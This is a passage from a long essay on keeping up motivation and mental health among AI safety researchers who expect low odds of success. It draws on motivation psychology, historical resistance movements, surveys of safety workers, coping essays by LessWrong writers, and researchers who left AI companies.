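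The remedy is to list the attempts before looking at how they ended. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, does something like this for 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. But the book counts only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, which would exclude Charter 77 in its first year and every movement that never grew to that size. Its figures are a fair guide for large protest movements but provide very little evidence about small groups with no visible prospects.

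The four cases show that people can be wrong about what is hopeless. A signatory who thought in 1977 that communism would outlive her was mistaken, though perhaps not unreasonable. If she gave free elections by 1990 a 2% chance, the fact that they happened doesn't prove her estimate was too low, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. The ghetto fighters thought they would lose, and they did. To judge whether her own estimate is too gloomy, a researcher needs evidence about AI, which these cases don't provide.

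### Survivors

In each of these cases, some people lived on to benefit or remember. Later generations took up Lay's cause, and Czechoslovakia still existed when communism fell. Even the ghetto fighters, who had the least hope for themselves, counted on others learning of their fight. Anielewicz wrote that a radio report on the fighting encouraged him because it meant that people outside the walls remembered them.

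Zalman Gradowski, one of the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the crematoria in Auschwitz, helped to organise a revolt there. Echoes & Reflections records that in September 1944 he buried a letter addressed to a "Dear finder". He wrote that he and his fellow prisoners had lost all hope. He no longer expected to live, but he asked the finder to search the ground for other documents so that people in the future could judge.

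A researcher who expects human extinction can't write for someone who will find her work later, or hope for the fighters' three lines in history or a hundred years of influence like Lay's. She can still learn from the good that people in these cases did for others at the time, such as the comfort that a failed petition gave to men in prison.

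## Keeping up motivation when expected success is low

A researcher can believe her work is worth doing and still put it off to answer email. According to expectancy-value theory, people are more motivated when they think success is more likely and when they value it more. The theory treats motivation as the product of these two factors, so people can have little motivation to pursue something they value highly if they think success is very unlikely.

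### Why long odds sap motivation

In *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, Atkinson (1957) modeled motivation as the product of three factors: how much a person generally wants to achieve, their estimate p of the chance of success, and how attractive success at the task is. He assumed that succeeding at harder tasks brings more pride, so he set the last factor to 1 − p. For a given person, motivation is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at a 50% chance of success and about one-thirteenth as high at 2%.

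The slope of the logistic success curve has the same form, so if Atkinson was right, people are most motivated to work where effort does the most good. That fits Yudkowsky's recollection that he fought hardest when he put humanity's chance at around 50%.

Atkinson tested the idea on female college students who competed for a small cash prize on two 20-minute tasks. He told them odds of winning that ranged from one in twenty to three in four, and they performed better at the middle odds than at the extremes. Those with the strongest desire to achieve did best at about one in three, perhaps because they overrated their chances.

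The formula also predicts that someone who starts out expecting an 80% chance of success and keeps failing will try harder until her estimate falls to 50%, and then lose interest. Someone who starts below 50% is predicted to lose interest from the first failure. A gloomy forecast might therefore energise an optimistic newcomer and discourage a colleague who was already pessimistic.

Atkinson expected people who fear failure more than they want success to prefer not to be tested at all. If they had to choose a task, he thought they would pick one that was very easy or nearly impossible, since failing at a nearly impossible task isn't embarrassing. In a study he cites, five-year-olds threw rings at a peg. Children with little desire to achieve were more likely to stand right next to the peg, or so far away that they had almost no chance.

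Some people may be drawn to AI safety because success seems so unlikely that failure wouldn't be their fault. Repeated failure wouldn't drive them out, because it would only confirm their belief that nobody could have succeeded. A researcher can ask herself whether she would still want her job if success were likely and failure would be her own fault.

Atkinson was describing pride in achievement, though, and humanity's survival would be worth just as much if it were easy to achieve. For a researcher who cares about the outcome, it makes more sense to drop the 1 − p term and include how long she has to wait, which Atkinson left out.

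Steel and König, in *Integrating Theories of Motivation* (2006), combined expectancy-value theory with research on how people discount the future. *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages* gives a simplified version of their formula:

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Impulsiveness here means how sharply a person discounts later rewards. Zhang and Ma (2024) followed people's progress through a long real-world task and found that those who discounted more also procrastinated more (*Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*).

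Suppose a researcher would get 100 units of satisfaction if her project succeeded, she would learn the result in five years, and her impulsiveness is 1 per year of delay.

| Task | Chance of success | Value | Delay | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project at long odds | 2% | 100 | 5 years | 0.33 |
| Project at even odds | 50% | 100 | 5 years | 8.3 |
| Answering email | 100% | 1 | none | 1 |
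| First experiment for the project | 50% | 5 | 1 month | 2.3 |

If the project has a 50% chance of success, it motivates her more than the email does from the first day, but at 2% it doesn't until the last year. The first experiment motivates her more than the email straight away, even though it is worth only a twentieth as much as the whole project, because she will know the result in a month and has an even chance of success.

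In this formula, value means the satisfaction a person expects, which rises more and more slowly as the stakes grow. Saving eight billion people doesn't feel a million times better than saving eight thousand. The expected-value case for AI safety can therefore be sound and still do little to motivate anyone.

Steel and König's full model gives long-odds projects a higher score, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat a 2% chance of a gain as if it were about 8%, and a 50% chance as if it were about 42%. With those weights, the long-odds project would score 1.35, which is higher than the email's score.

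Those estimates come from gambles in which experimenters told people the odds. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learned the odds through repeated trials tended to give rare outcomes too little weight. A newcomer who has read a forecast giving a 2% chance of success may therefore work more eagerly than a veteran who has watched one project after another fail, even if both would estimate the same chance.

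The worked numbers illustrate a tendency but can't predict what a particular person will do. Steel and König cite a meta-analysis in which expectancy times value predicted behaviour rather weakly, and less well than people's stated intentions did.

### Why hard goals can raise performance

Decades of experiments led Edwin Locke and Gary Latham to what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, they reported that performance rose roughly linearly with the difficulty of people's goals. It levelled off or fell only when people reached the limits of their ability or lost their commitment to the goal.

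Locke and Latham reconciled this with expectancy-value theory by separating two comparisons. Among people with the same goal, those who are more confident do better, as the theory predicts. But people with a hard goal do better than people with an easy one, even though they are less confident of reaching it. If one group has to think of four uses for a brick and another has to think of twelve, the second group will be less confident but come up with more uses.

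The expected chance of success still matters because it affects whether people commit to the work. Difficulty may lead a committed researcher to work harder, but it may also put off someone who is still deciding.

However, most of these experiments rewarded partial success. Someone who aims at twelve uses and finds nine has still done better than everyone who stopped at four. A researcher who aims to prevent extinction gets no such credit if humanity dies out, except for any delay she achieved. She is more likely to get the benefits of a hard goal from a nearer target, such as finding five ways to fool a monitoring system by the end of the month.

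The research also raises a problem for anyone who adopts Sabien's goal of doing their best. Locke and Latham found that people told to "do your best" did worse than people with specific, difficult goals, because each person could decide what counted as their best. Sabien's goal therefore seems poorly suited to planning a week's work, though it may still be a good way to judge a life.

Specific targets can hurt performance when people don't yet know how to do a task. In a simulation of air traffic control, trainees with specific performance targets did worse early on, apparently because the targets took up attention they needed for learning. Locke and Latham recommend learning goals in such cases. Much of AI safety involves tasks people don't yet know how to do, so "find out why the monitor misses these cases" may be a better goal for the month than "raise its accuracy to 95%".

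### Helplessness and the lack of feedback

The best-known research on people and animals that stop trying began with dogs. In an experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967, one group of dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks.

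The next day, Seligman and Maier put all the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs from the second group failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials, while nearly all the others learned to jump. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference had to come from whether the dogs had been able to control them. Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that their actions were useless, and called this learned helplessness.

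Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman decided they had it backwards. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argued from experiments on rats that passivity is the normal, unlearned response to prolonged suffering, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Shocks activate cells in the brainstem that make the animal passive. If a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive as rats that couldn't.

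Under the original theory, a researcher who got no feedback wouldn't become helpless, because she would first have to learn that her work made no difference, and a lack of evidence couldn't teach her that. Under the revised theory, she may gradually become passive unless something shows her that her actions have effects. AI safety researchers get bad news every week and may never see evidence that anyone's work has improved humanity's chances.

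An AI safety researcher's situation is very different from that of rats given electric shocks. She can understand why her work might help without seeing it happen, and reading a bleak forecast is much milder than being shocked. Still, rats that had first controlled one source of stress later coped better with a different one that they couldn't control. If people are similar, Duleba's advice to strive at things within one's control, even things unconnected with AI, could protect a researcher's ability to work as well as her mood. She would have to make sure that an unrelated activity, such as repairing bicycles, didn't replace her job.

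### Small wins and daily progress

In his 1984 essay *Small Wins*, the organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that people who define a problem on a huge scale become too agitated or discouraged to think well about it. He recommended that they look instead for "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". In one of his examples, gay rights campaigners wanted the Library of Congress to stop classifying books about their movement under abnormal sexual relations, and in 1972 the library moved the books to a new category. Nobody can deny that a change like this happened, and it may attract allies and reveal the next opportunity, even though it doesn't end discrimination.

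Weick's essay supports its argument with selected stories rather than a systematic sample. He picked movements that had achieved something, and a different writer could collect stories of small wins that achieved nothing further.

Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer gathered much better evidence for *The Progress Principle* (2011). They asked 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies to fill in a short diary every working day, and received nearly 12,000 entries. People reported progress on 76% of the days when their mood was best and on only 25% of the days when it was worst. They reported setbacks on 13% of the best days and 67% of the worst. Many of these events were minor, but more than a quarter of the incidents that hardly affected a project had a large effect on how people felt about it.

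The diaries can't show how much of this was cause and effect. Each participant reported both their mood and the day's events, and someone in a good mood may describe an ordinary afternoon as progress. The participants were also designing products and solving technical problems for companies, where managers and customers could tell them whether their work succeeded.

Steel and König's model suggests why dividing up a project might help. In a hypothetical example, a person with ninety days to finish a project splits it into three subgoals, each worth 80% as much to her as the whole. Because one of the rewards is always fairly near, she spends thirty days working instead of fifteen. But subgoals become less satisfying as they get easier, and past some point that loss outweighs the benefit of a shorter wait. Steel and König expected impulsive people to need smaller and more frequent goals than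 people with a strong desire to achieve.

### Whether survival odds can serve as progress

Yudkowsky's dignity points, which are measured in log-odds of humanity's survival, were meant to motivate people the way small wins do on other large problems. Unlike a small win, though, a change in those log-odds isn't something people can see has happened.

In principle, this needn't stop the points from working. The people in Amabile and Kramer's study responded to the progress they perceived, whether or not they were right. A researcher who believes she has added a hundredth of a bit may be as happy as an engineer whose prototype has passed a test. But she would be equally happy if she were wrong, and unlike the engineer, she won't find out that she was.

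Following the odds from week to week could also make her feel worse. Suppose her work adds a thousandth of a bit in a month. If a new forecast persuades her to lower her estimate of humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 4%, that is a loss of about 0.34 bits, more than 300 times as large. She won't be able to see her own contribution among changes of that size, and most of what she notices will be setbacks. Amabile and Kramer found that a setback reduced people's happiness more than twice as much as progress increased it.

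For her morale, she would do better to count finished work, such as a test that another team now uses or a clause that a ministry has accepted. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 138 experiments, Benjamin Harkin and colleagues found that getting people to track their progress made them moderately more likely to reach their goals. The effect was larger when people wrote their progress down or reported it in public. Many of the goals were ones like losing weight, which a person can measure by stepping on a scale. Safety researchers have no measure that direct, and a list of finished work is the closest substitute.

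### Giving up one goal and taking up another

Psychologists who study unattainable goals often recommend letting go of them, which AI safety researchers resist. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguished goal disengagement, the ability to stop both working for a goal and feeling committed to it, from goal re-engagement, the ability to find a meaningful new goal. They asked students, younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer, how they usually reacted when they had to give up a goal. People who found it easier to let go and to start something else generally reported greater wellbeing.

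Later research suggests that re-engaging with new goals matters more than disengaging from old ones. A 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples, which Wrosch co-wrote, found that quality of life had a correlation of 0.08 with disengagement and 0.19 with re-engagement. Both correlations are small, and neither establishes causation, since people who are already doing well may find it easier to take up something new.

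The parents are the most interesting case for AI safety because presumably none of them had given up on their child. They more likely dropped other goals that the illness had put out of reach, such as a promotion or a long-planned trip. A researcher could similarly give up hope of a famous breakthrough, or of a quiet academic career, without giving up on humanity.

Sabien takes up a new goal, doing his best, and tries to stop his peace of mind from depending on survival, but he still works for survival as hard as before. He withdraws some of his commitment but none of his effort, whereas Wrosch and colleagues define disengagement as withdrawing both, so we can't tell from their results whether Sabien's combination is good for people. Their results also concern goals that really are out of reach, and someone who disengages from a goal with a 5% chance of success may feel better but still have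 made a mistake.

### When ordinary action seems useless

Most people who think that nothing will help do nothing, but a few may turn to extreme action. *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Nicole Tausch and colleagues, 2011) reports surveys of 332 German students during protests against tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India and 466 Muslims in Britain. Those who thought their group could achieve something by acting together were more willing to take part in ordinary protest, such as demonstrations, while those who thought it couldn't were generally more willing to support extreme action. Anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest, and contempt for opponents with extreme action.

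Tausch and colleagues suggested that people who see no legitimate way to succeed may feel they have nothing to lose. But each survey questioned people only once, so cause and effect could be reversed. A student who already wants to throw stones has a motive for saying that petitions don't work. Also, far more people support violence on a questionnaire than commit it.

The similar pattern in three quite different groups is a kind of replication, but later studies have not found the link consistently. Rim Saab and colleagues (2016) asked people separately how effective they thought peaceful and aggressive action were, and found that support for aggression also depended on believing that aggression works. This explanation is more plausible than despair alone, because someone who thinks nothing will work has little reason to take risks.

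These results are relevant to Ladish's critics' worry about reckless readers. Telling people that every ordinary plan will fail may remove one of the beliefs that keep them peaceful. Yudkowsky told them this, but he also insisted that extreme and unethical acts would fail too, which works against the belief that such acts could succeed. A warning that leaves out this second point is more dangerous. It would be safer still to give frightened people something lawful to do that has a real chance of working, as groups like PauseAI try to do.

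### Surveys of AI safety workers

In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on large global problems, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, described a 2026 survey of people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The most common complaint was difficulty switching off from work, reported by 68%, followed by some burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). If low odds of success simply drained people's motivation, we would expect them to complain more about struggling to start work.

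The typical respondent ticked six problems from a list. Just over half said such problems had hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) adds that 29% reported hopelessness or depression and 22% reported fear of death, so despair was much less common than overwork.

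In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), a senior programme manager in the field suggests that when people think their work might help prevent extinction, there is always another reason to keep going, and a free evening is hard to justify. Greenberg answers that even athletes who care only about winning the Olympics don't train at full effort every day, because they would get injured. He also warns that weighing the evidence for a frightening thought, a standard therapy exercise, does little for people who have already done so and concluded that the danger is real.

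Low morale may come from job insecurity rather than fear of the end of the world. A commenter on Hazell's post compared the results with surveys of early-career academics, including one in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another commenter objected that AI safety is better funded. The first replied that many newcomers live from one short fellowship to the next, which is even less secure than a postdoc. If the first commenter is right, longer contracts might improve morale more than any philosophical argument for hope.

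The survey has serious limits. People chose whether to answer it, and those with problems may have been more likely to respond. Even if the 80 respondents had been a random sample, 45% of them had considered cutting back, but the share in the whole group could easily have been 34% or 56%. Anyone who had already lost heart and left was unlikely to answer, which may be one reason overwork looks so much more common than despair.

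Greenberg mainly asked about people's difficulties and what had helped, not their chances of success. The best recent source on those chances is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (February 2026). Before a summit on existential risk, 59 of the attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine respondents (15%) gave 70% or more.

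Critics of that survey objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one part of the field, and that some of the best-known pessimists and campaigners might be missing. The survey also had no questions about morale, or about whether people expected their own projects to work. Still, its results suggest that the typical leader in AI safety expects humanity to survive this century, so the exhaustion Greenberg found needn't come from expecting to fail.

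The two surveys had different respondents, so combining them can't show whether the most pessimistic people are also the most discouraged. Finding out would require asking the same workers about both their morale and how likely they think success is, and continuing to survey those who leave.

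## Choosing a framing and telling when it fails

Nobody has compared the framings in a trial, and no survey yet shows which one will keep an AI safety worker going, so she has to choose from what other people say worked for them. Most of these people write on LessWrong, and those who coped well enough to write an essay about it are probably not typical.

### Ruby's way of making room for despair

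Ruby published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2025, the year after becoming a parent. It compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness, including Ruby's baby daughter, who may not live to be a teenager.

Ruby recommends accepting the painful feelings and then pursuing whatever good is still available. The acceptance applies only to the feelings, since Ruby still wants to prevent the catastrophe. The idea comes partly from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to stop fighting unpleasant emotions. Ruby thinks that people can bear almost any emotion and still enjoy a good meal while feeling it. Desperation to escape the emotion does more harm than the emotion itself, because it pushes people into plans that don't help. A researcher who reads a frightening forecast at midnight and wants to resign can wait until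 morning to decide.

Ruby divides good things into those people can "harvest" now and those they "sow" for later. Most of the possible value lies in the future, but the future may never come, and people work better if they have some pleasure now. Someone who never enjoys anything may also forget what she is trying to save. Ruby compares giving up present good because the future may be lost to burning your last $1,000 after a fire has destroyed the other $999,000.

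Because the guide rules out looking away from doom, Ruby expects to think about it slightly too much, but prefers that to the usual mistake of hardly thinking about it. Ruby calls the work "creating space for miracles", and doesn't think a good person would retire to the countryside while a miracle is still possible.

One reader thought this sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to prove that one takes doom seriously enough. The reader suggested spending a few minutes arguing privately that p(doom) is close to zero. Ruby had also recommended exposure therapy for people who can't think about anything else, but the exposure was to painful thoughts about doom, which could make things worse for someone whose compulsion is to keep looking at doom. The objection doesn't refute the guide, but it suggests that looking at doom has stopped being useful when it no longer changes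 any decision.

Another reader objected that p(doom) is subjective, so nobody should live as if they knew theirs was right. Someone replied that a person who thinks a drink is 90% likely to be poison will act on that belief. That is true, but a person who refuses a drink loses almost nothing. Before giving up a degree or a pension because of her p(doom), someone should ask how badly off she would be if she were wrong.

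### Yudkowsky's decision to stay sane

Yudkowsky explained his methods in December 2025 because Raymond Arnold asked him to, though he doubted they would help anyone. He writes fiction, and since he was about nine he has refused to become the obvious character a bad author would make of him. He thinks most journalists who ask how he is coping want a story about a tortured soul.

Yudkowsky also refuses to make the end of the world about himself. He recalls someone who had expected to build human-level AI and who, after meeting him, began agonising about having almost destroyed the world. The overconfidence bothered Yudkowsky less than the guilt, which kept that person at the centre of the story. As a teenager, Yudkowsky had tried to speed up self-improving AI. He later reviewed his mistakes and changed his policies without making a show of regret.

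His third method is to decide to stay sane. He says that part of his mind stores plans in a form that feels like predictions. On the rare occasions when he uses this to get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. He regards the picture as a plan he can edit, so he isn't trying to persuade himself that he will get up. In the same way, he doesn't store a picture of himself falling apart when the news gets worse. Someone who keeps telling herself that a breakdown would be natural may be storing a plan to have one.

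One reader found all three methods easy to follow. Another tried the bed technique and couldn't do it, but the problem went away anyway. A method may help for reasons unrelated to its author's explanation, so it makes sense to be careful with testimony.

A commenter argued that contempt for drama can be a way to avoid uncomfortable information. If a journalist asks how Yudkowsky copes because she has become frightened herself, brushing her off wastes a chance to inform the public. Yudkowsky said elsewhere in the comments that he would answer a worried journalist very differently. But someone who copies him and treats distress as bad writing may still ignore a colleague who is distressed for a good reason.

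The methods also do little for ordinary anxiety. One reader had no plans to go insane but was anxious about everyone dying. He had once slept badly until his girlfriend pointed out that he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about extinction risks, in bed. He slept well again after he stopped. Yudkowsky agreed that feeling less awful was a different problem from staying sane. Being more willing to spend money had helped him feel less awful, and so had starting a relationship on the assumption that he and his partner might both be dead soon.

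A reader who wanted to campaign for AI safety had a different problem and wrote, "A fixed 99% doesn't call me to action; it calls me to make peace." This reader needs evidence that the odds can change, which techniques for staying calm can't provide.

### Grief, mood and turning twenty

Duleba's 2023 essay describes how she grieves. She pictures in detail the future she has lost and reminds herself that it was only a prediction. Then she compares it with the world she now expects, including any differences that come as a relief. Once the feelings have passed, she drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her life. She thinks people who numb themselves for too long end up sleepwalking through life.

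The framing didn't work for everyone. One reader envied their wife, who had never heard of these forecasts, resented the people who had declared defeat, and decided to leave LessWrong for good.

Soares advises people to stop letting the state of the world set their mood. He compares grimness to a gauge with at most a dozen settings. Millions of people die of disease every year, so a gauge that tracked the state of the world would always be at its maximum. He would set it according to the task at hand, becoming grim when the work is hard and relaxing when there is time to rest. He sees nothing wrong with facing the worst, feeling determined, and then going on a picnic.

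Ruby disagrees, and thinks it's appropriate to feel bad while the world is in a bad state. A commenter in the 2022 debate about dignity thought that each kind of advice suits some people, and that either is risky for someone who doesn't know about the other. This seems right. Someone who can't work after reading each new forecast should try Soares's advice, and someone who is always cheerful and hasn't checked her results for months should try Ruby's.

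Parv Mahajan was a student about to turn 20 when he published *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025). He had stopped going to lectures and was using AI to finish month-long projects in days. He expected his effect on the risk to "round down to zero", but felt he would never get the chance if he didn't try now. For months he had cried at the sight of a leaf or a building because he didn't want the world to end.

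A reader advised Mahajan to aim at lowering p(doom) by 0.01% or even 0.0001%, and to believe in himself, because the people whose work turns out to be crucial can't know it beforehand and might otherwise give up. Mahajan agreed with most of this but warned against believing things to raise morale, since important people could then get a false picture of the risk. He also had warning signs for burnout, which he called "canaries", and had planned which work to drop if he needed to. Anyone using a framing could borrow this idea.

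### How Ruby judged the other essays

In a companion survey, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby comments on nine essays. Dignity points basically work for Ruby. Playing to one's outs seems mostly fine, but Ruby worries that it leads people to make unrealistic plans, or to look for one complete strategy when a partial improvement would help. Ruby thinks Turner's reply to Yudkowsky reads like a pep talk and is close to denial. Ruby likes C. S. Lewis's wish that the atomic bomb should find people "doing sensible and human things", but objects that Lewis writes as if nobody could do anything about the bomb.

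A writer called Sarah works in a "Fast World", where superintelligence is a few years away, and lives the rest of the time in a "Slow World", where it isn't. She admits that this is a form of denial. A footnote in the *Slow Guide* says that her approach breaks the rule against looking away, but Ruby suggests in the survey that it is fine to put the feelings aside for blocks of time and harmful to avoid them altogether.

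These are one person's reactions, and Ruby mostly prefers the essays that resemble Ruby's own. The survey is still useful because Ruby asks how each approach could go wrong.

### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure is a synthesis of all this advice. None of the writers proposes it as a whole, and nobody has tested it.

1. Write down your estimate of humanity's chance, with the outcome and the period it covers, and your estimate of the chance that your own work will matter. Add what would change each one.
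2. Name the failure you are most prone to. Go by what you actually did in the past three months, and ask someone who works with you.
3. Pick the framing that guards against that failure.
4. Choose a sign that the framing is going wrong, preferably one that another person could notice.
5. Set a date for a review, and keep to the framing until then unless the sign appears or your health suffers.

For the first step, Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) advises people to form their own picture of the danger instead of adopting a famous person's. The second step matters because people need different things. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023) suggests that some readers need to grieve, while others need to be kinder to themselves or turn their terror into motivation.

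| Framing | What it guards against | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity points | Giving up because survival seems out of reach | You can't explain how your work would help anyone survive |
| Playing to your outs | Settling for a respectable defeat | Your plan needs a second unlikely assumption, then a third |
| Doing your best | Peace of mind that depends on the result | Your method keeps failing and you don't change it |
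| Accepting the feelings and making space for miracles | Comforting beliefs and distraction | You read forecasts for hours and decide nothing |
| Refusing the dramatic role | Panic and self-absorption | You dismiss worried people or hide that you need help |
| Grieving on purpose | Numbness | You no longer get back to the rest of your life afterwards |
| Detaching your mood from the world | Losing days of work to bad news | You stop looking at evidence about your own project |
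| Hope as a daily practice | Never getting started | You feel better after each activity, but nobody uses what you produce |

A framing that prevents one failure can encourage the opposite one. Someone who already accepts everything calmly has little to gain from more acceptance.

### An example

Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 5% chance of reaching the end of 2046 without an AI catastrophe. She is developing a way to detect deception in AI models, and she thinks the project has a 1 in 50 chance of mattering.

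She first has to decide what "mattering" means. If she means making the difference between survival and catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival without her project would be only 3%, and she would be crediting one project with two-fifths of the total 5% chance. She more plausibly means a 1 in 50 chance that the method works and developers adopt it. If that doubled the odds of survival, the chance would rise from 5% to 9.5%, and the project would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of making the difference. If it improved the odds by only 1%, the project's chance would be about 1 in 105,000. Both are far higher than 1 in 164 million, the threshold below which malaria donations did more good in the earlier comparison.

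Next she writes down what would change her estimate of 1 in 50. Another team will try her method on a larger model by March. She thinks the method has an 80% chance of passing if it is ever going to matter, and 30% if it isn't. A pass would raise her estimate to about 1 in 19, and a failure would lower it to about 1 in 170. She gives her next-best idea a 1 in 100 chance of mattering as much, so she decides in advance to switch to it if the test fails.

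Her work diary shows that she lost about two days of work after each gloomy forecast she read in the autumn. She hasn't been making fantasy plans or hiding from bad news, so she chooses Soares's advice and reads forecasts only on the first of each month. Since she might start avoiding bad news about her own method, she asks a colleague to speak up if she leaves a test result unread for a week. She sets the review for 1 March 2027.

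Suppose that by March she loses half a day to each forecast instead of two, and her method has failed the test. She should keep the framing and drop the project. She could easily confuse the two by blaming the framing for the failed test, or by continuing the project because she feels well. A few forecasts are weak evidence that the framing helped, and she may have just had a better winter, but it takes little effort to keep using it.

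Dignity points might better suit a colleague who has the same estimates but keeps assuming that governments will slow AI down in time for his method, because a plan that works only with luck earns few points.

### Leaving, or working somewhere else

The review may show that she should stop working for a while. Ruby's guide counts people as not okay if, for example, they can't function or are likely to get worse if nothing changes. Someone in that state should step back from the work and get help before trying another framing. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for problems of brain chemistry, which he thinks medication may treat better than clearer thinking.

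Leaving can also be permanent. When the reader who envied their wife decided to leave LessWrong, Duleba supported the decision and hoped they had someone to talk to. The research on giving up goals suggests people who leave do better if they have something new to take up.

Other people keep the goal and change where they work. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that leaving reduces the risk.

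Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and he could hardly have reached that many people by staying. The fiftieth person to resign won't get the same attention, so people who leave later need a better reason than publicity.

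About two weeks before Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR and hold AI companies to account from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and doing so let him continue that work.

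A researcher at one of these companies should take that seriously, especially if she loves her job. But people who leave can deceive themselves too, because leaving ends the discomfort of working for a company they distrust. And if everyone who was worried followed Bengio's advice, only unworried people would remain on the companies' safety teams. Whether she should leave depends on who would replace her and what she could do elsewhere.

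She can decide in advance what would make her leave, just as she decided when to drop her project. For example, she might resign if the company releases a model over her team's written objection. She should tell a friend outside the company what the condition is, because by the time it is met she may have found a reason to stay.
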